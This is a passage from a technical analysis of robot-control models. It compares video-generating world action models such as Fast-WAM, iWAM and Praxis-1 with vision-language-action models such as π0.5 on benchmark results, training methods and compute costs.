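Yuan and colleagues argue that it probably doesn't, because most of the benefit of video comes during training. *iWAM* (2026), by Kapoor, Mark and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Yan and colleagues' results help explain the disagreement, because Flex-π can work either way.

| Test | Source | With generated video | Without it |
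|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | Yuan and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| RoboTwin, 550 demonstrations per task | Yuan and colleagues | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| RoboTwin, 550 demonstrations per task | Yan and colleagues | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Five RoboTwin tasks, 50 demonstrations per task | Yan and colleagues | 60.4% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, with altered scenes and instructions | Kapoor and colleagues | 51.6% | 44.5% |
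| Simulated tasks in unseen settings | Kapoor and colleagues | 96.7% | 9.2% |
| Real tasks in unseen settings | Kapoor and colleagues | 80.0% | 13.3% |

(RoboTwin is a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In its row with 550 demonstrations, Flex-π also generates 3D maps and object features.)

Generating video helps when demonstrations are scarce or the setting is new, but it makes no visible difference when the robot has many demonstrations of the tasks it is tested on. The Stanford researchers found no benefit from conditioning actions on the predicted video, but they too tested mostly familiar tasks.

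#### The case for learning from video only in training

Yuan and colleagues' best evidence comes from a version of Fast-WAM that learned only from actions during robot training. Its success rate fell from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin and from 97.6% to 93.5% on LIBERO. On a real robot, it folded a towel in 10% of attempts. Skipping video at run time reduced success rates far less in every test.

Because this version still started from Wan 2.2, the experiment shows the benefit of continuing to predict video while learning from robot demonstrations, not the value of video pretraining. A company that fine-tunes Praxis-1 should therefore be wary of training on actions alone. The *X-World* experiments found almost no loss in performance from doing so, but only after the model had been through two further stages of training on video and robot actions.

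The RoboTwin results also vary widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90 of 100 attempts, while the version that generated video first succeeded in 50. Fast-WAM also did better at opening a microwave and putting a can in a basket. On the other 47 tasks combined, the video-first version was about one point better. Generating video seems to help with some tasks and hurt performance on others, but this is weak evidence because the three tasks were picked out after seeing the results.

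The towel test results are also more mixed than the simulated averages. Of the Fast-WAM versions, the one that generated video first succeeded most often, but the one that skipped video finished faster.

#### The case for generating video at run time

Kapoor and colleagues trained both kinds of model on DROID, starting from the same version of Wan 2.2, and tested them in places that don't appear in DROID. In one real-world task, the robot had to put three blocks in a bowl. The model without generated video placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never placed all three. The video-first model placed all three in 85% of attempts.

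The model without video often handled the wrong object, or gave up on the right one after missing a grasp. This is likely because it had to learn from robot data how instructions relate to movements, without a predicted video to show what should happen.

Each model made 120 simulated attempts, so the difference is much too large to be luck. But Fast-WAM's 9.2% success rate is so low that skipping video generation can't be the whole explanation. The VLA π0.5 doesn't generate video either, and it succeeded in 65.0% of attempts at the same tasks. π0.5 put a cube in a bowl 95% of the time, while Fast-WAM never did.

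π0.5 had learned from much more robot data before it saw DROID. Perhaps a policy can learn to handle new settings either from a lot of robot data or by generating video, and Fast-WAM had neither advantage. It would be useful to repeat the test with a version of Fast-WAM that had the same robot pretraining as π0.5.

### Getting the benefit without the full video

Kapoor and colleagues also built iWAM, a model that gets most of the benefit of a predicted future with a single pass through the video network.

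An ordinary flow-matching model can't do this reliably. As in the earlier example of the bottle, its first pass gives only an average of the possible futures. iWAM instead learns the average velocity along the whole path from noise to a finished video, so that

future = noise − average velocity

and one pass is enough to point towards a particular future. The robot doesn't need the finished picture. The action network reads the hidden states from that pass.

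Training works as follows:

1. The program takes the real future from a demonstration and runs the video model backwards, to find the noise that would have produced it.
2. It runs the model forwards once from that noise and saves the hidden states.
3. The action network learns to turn those hidden states into the recorded actions.

At run time there is no recorded future, so the program starts from random noise and skips the first step.

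Running the model backwards is essential. If training used random noise, the hidden states might represent an arm passing the bottle on the right while the recorded actions moved it past on the left. The action network would then learn not to rely on the hidden states. A version trained with random noise succeeded in less than 3% of attempts in the simulated DROID tests.

iWAM's faster version succeeded in 91.7% of those attempts and takes about a sixth as long to plan as the video-first model. On real robots, it succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts and the video-first model in 48, which is too close to call.

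Another compromise is to predict a simpler version of the future. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts a short series of codes for the intended movement and uses them to guide the actions. The model learns the codes from first-person video without action labels.

### What this means for a 27-billion-parameter model

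The dispute matters more for Praxis-1 than for Fast-WAM because Praxis-1's network is larger, so each pass takes longer. On Jetson Thor, eight passes that each read all of Praxis-1's 16-bit weights would take up the full 1.6 seconds of a plan. A method like iWAM's would need one pass through the large network, then a few through a much smaller action network.

A developer can't safely get this saving just by switching off Praxis-1's video. Fast-WAM was trained to act without seeing future video, and Flex-π was trained on different combinations of inputs and outputs. A joint model trained only with video alongside its actions might behave unpredictably without it. Runway's licence allows developers to fine-tune Praxis-1 to work without the video, but the new version would need its own tests.

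Keeping the video makes the most sense for the customers Runway most wants to reach. A company with half an hour of demonstrations is in a situation much closer to the tests with few demonstrations or new settings than to the ones with 550 demonstrations per task. A factory that repeats one job and has recorded it thousands of times could probably do without the video.

### What does Praxis-1's size buy?

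Praxis-1's small lead over FLUX 3 Action on RoboLab-120 could be luck. It does better on the harder tasks, where one might expect extra capacity to help, but that advantage could also come from different training data.

Larger models can do much better than smaller ones in the same family. On RoboLab-120, NVIDIA's 16-billion-parameter policy scored 36.8% and its 4-billion-parameter policy scored 22.9%. But size is a poor predictor of performance across families, as seen on the leaderboard. Runway would need to train a smaller version of Praxis-1 on the same data to show how much the model's size contributes to its performance.

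At 16 bits per parameter, Praxis-1's weights take 54 GB, which is too much for an RTX 5090, while FLUX 3 Action's take 14 GB and fit on the card.

Praxis-1's speed depends on how many parameters it uses at each step, so the table below gives rough estimates for three parameter counts. The estimates start from FLUX 3 Action's real-time factor of 0.048 on a B200 and assume that computing time rises in proportion to the parameters used. They also assume that both models take the same number of denoising steps and generate the same amount of video per second of movement.

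| Parameters used at each step | Time to compute a 1.6-second plan | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.08 s | 0.15 s |
| 14 billion | 0.15 s | 0.31 s |
| 27 billion | 0.30 s | 0.59 s |

Even the slowest case leaves plenty of time on a B200, so Praxis-1's size should not prevent real-time control from a data centre. Its size is a concern on smaller processors, especially one the robot has to carry. FLUX 3 Action is the safer choice for those until someone publishes timings for Praxis-1.

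A company could also spend its computing budget on a separate planner. Black Forest Labs tested systems in which a large reasoning model decides what to do and a fast policy carries it out. It found that fast control gave up to 53.64% more success per dollar. For a long job such as clearing a table, a 7-billion-parameter policy with a good planner might do better than a 27-billion-parameter policy on its own. Praxis-1 could use a planner too, but each call to the policy would probably cost more.

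Praxis-1 may still be worth its size if it needs fewer demonstrations. A company buys an extra processor once but has to record new demonstrations for each task. Fine-tuning both models on the same half hour of recordings and comparing them on the same robot would show whether Praxis-1 needs fewer.

### The case for VLAs

A VLA such as π0.5 is small and quick. Its 3.3 billion parameters take less than 7 GB at 16 bits, and it doesn't have to process future video. It can also perform very well on a task it was trained on. In Yuan and colleagues' towel-folding test, π0.5 had the highest success rate and the shortest completion time, ahead of every version of Fast-WAM.

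That result depended on π0.5's earlier robot training. When trained without it, π0.5 did much worse than all the versions of Fast-WAM that had learned from video. Yan and colleagues also found that Flex-π succeeded about 3.5 times as often as π0.5 across five difficult two-armed tasks, including putting a pen in a soft pencil case and zipping it shut.

The best version of Qwen-RobotManip, a newer VLA, scored 93.9% on RoboTwin, well above π0.5's 79.8% and just below Flex-π's 94.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes details of familiar tasks such as lighting, camera positions and wording, it scored 91.4%, almost three points higher than Flex-π. Another VLA, BiMind v0.5, is ahead of Praxis-1 on RoboLab-120.

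Qwen-RobotManip needed about 38,100 hours of pretraining data to do this, 76 times as much as Flex-π used for its robot pretraining. Without that data, the standard version's score on LIBERO-Plus fell from 89.0% to 78.3%, ten points below Flex-π. The comparison is somewhat skewed in Flex-π's favor because it leaves out the enormous amount of video used to train Wan 2.2. But ordinary video is much cheaper to collect than robot recordings, so Flex-π's approach is still more practical for a company with little robot data.

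Training a VLA to control a robot can also make it worse at understanding language and images. NVIDIA describes several VLAs that had this problem, and a method that prevents it by stopping the action errors from changing the pretrained network. In the same post, NVIDIA reports that a newer VLA, π0.7, learns faster when it receives a picture of the desired result. A video model could supply such a picture as a predicted goal, without generating a whole video for every plan.
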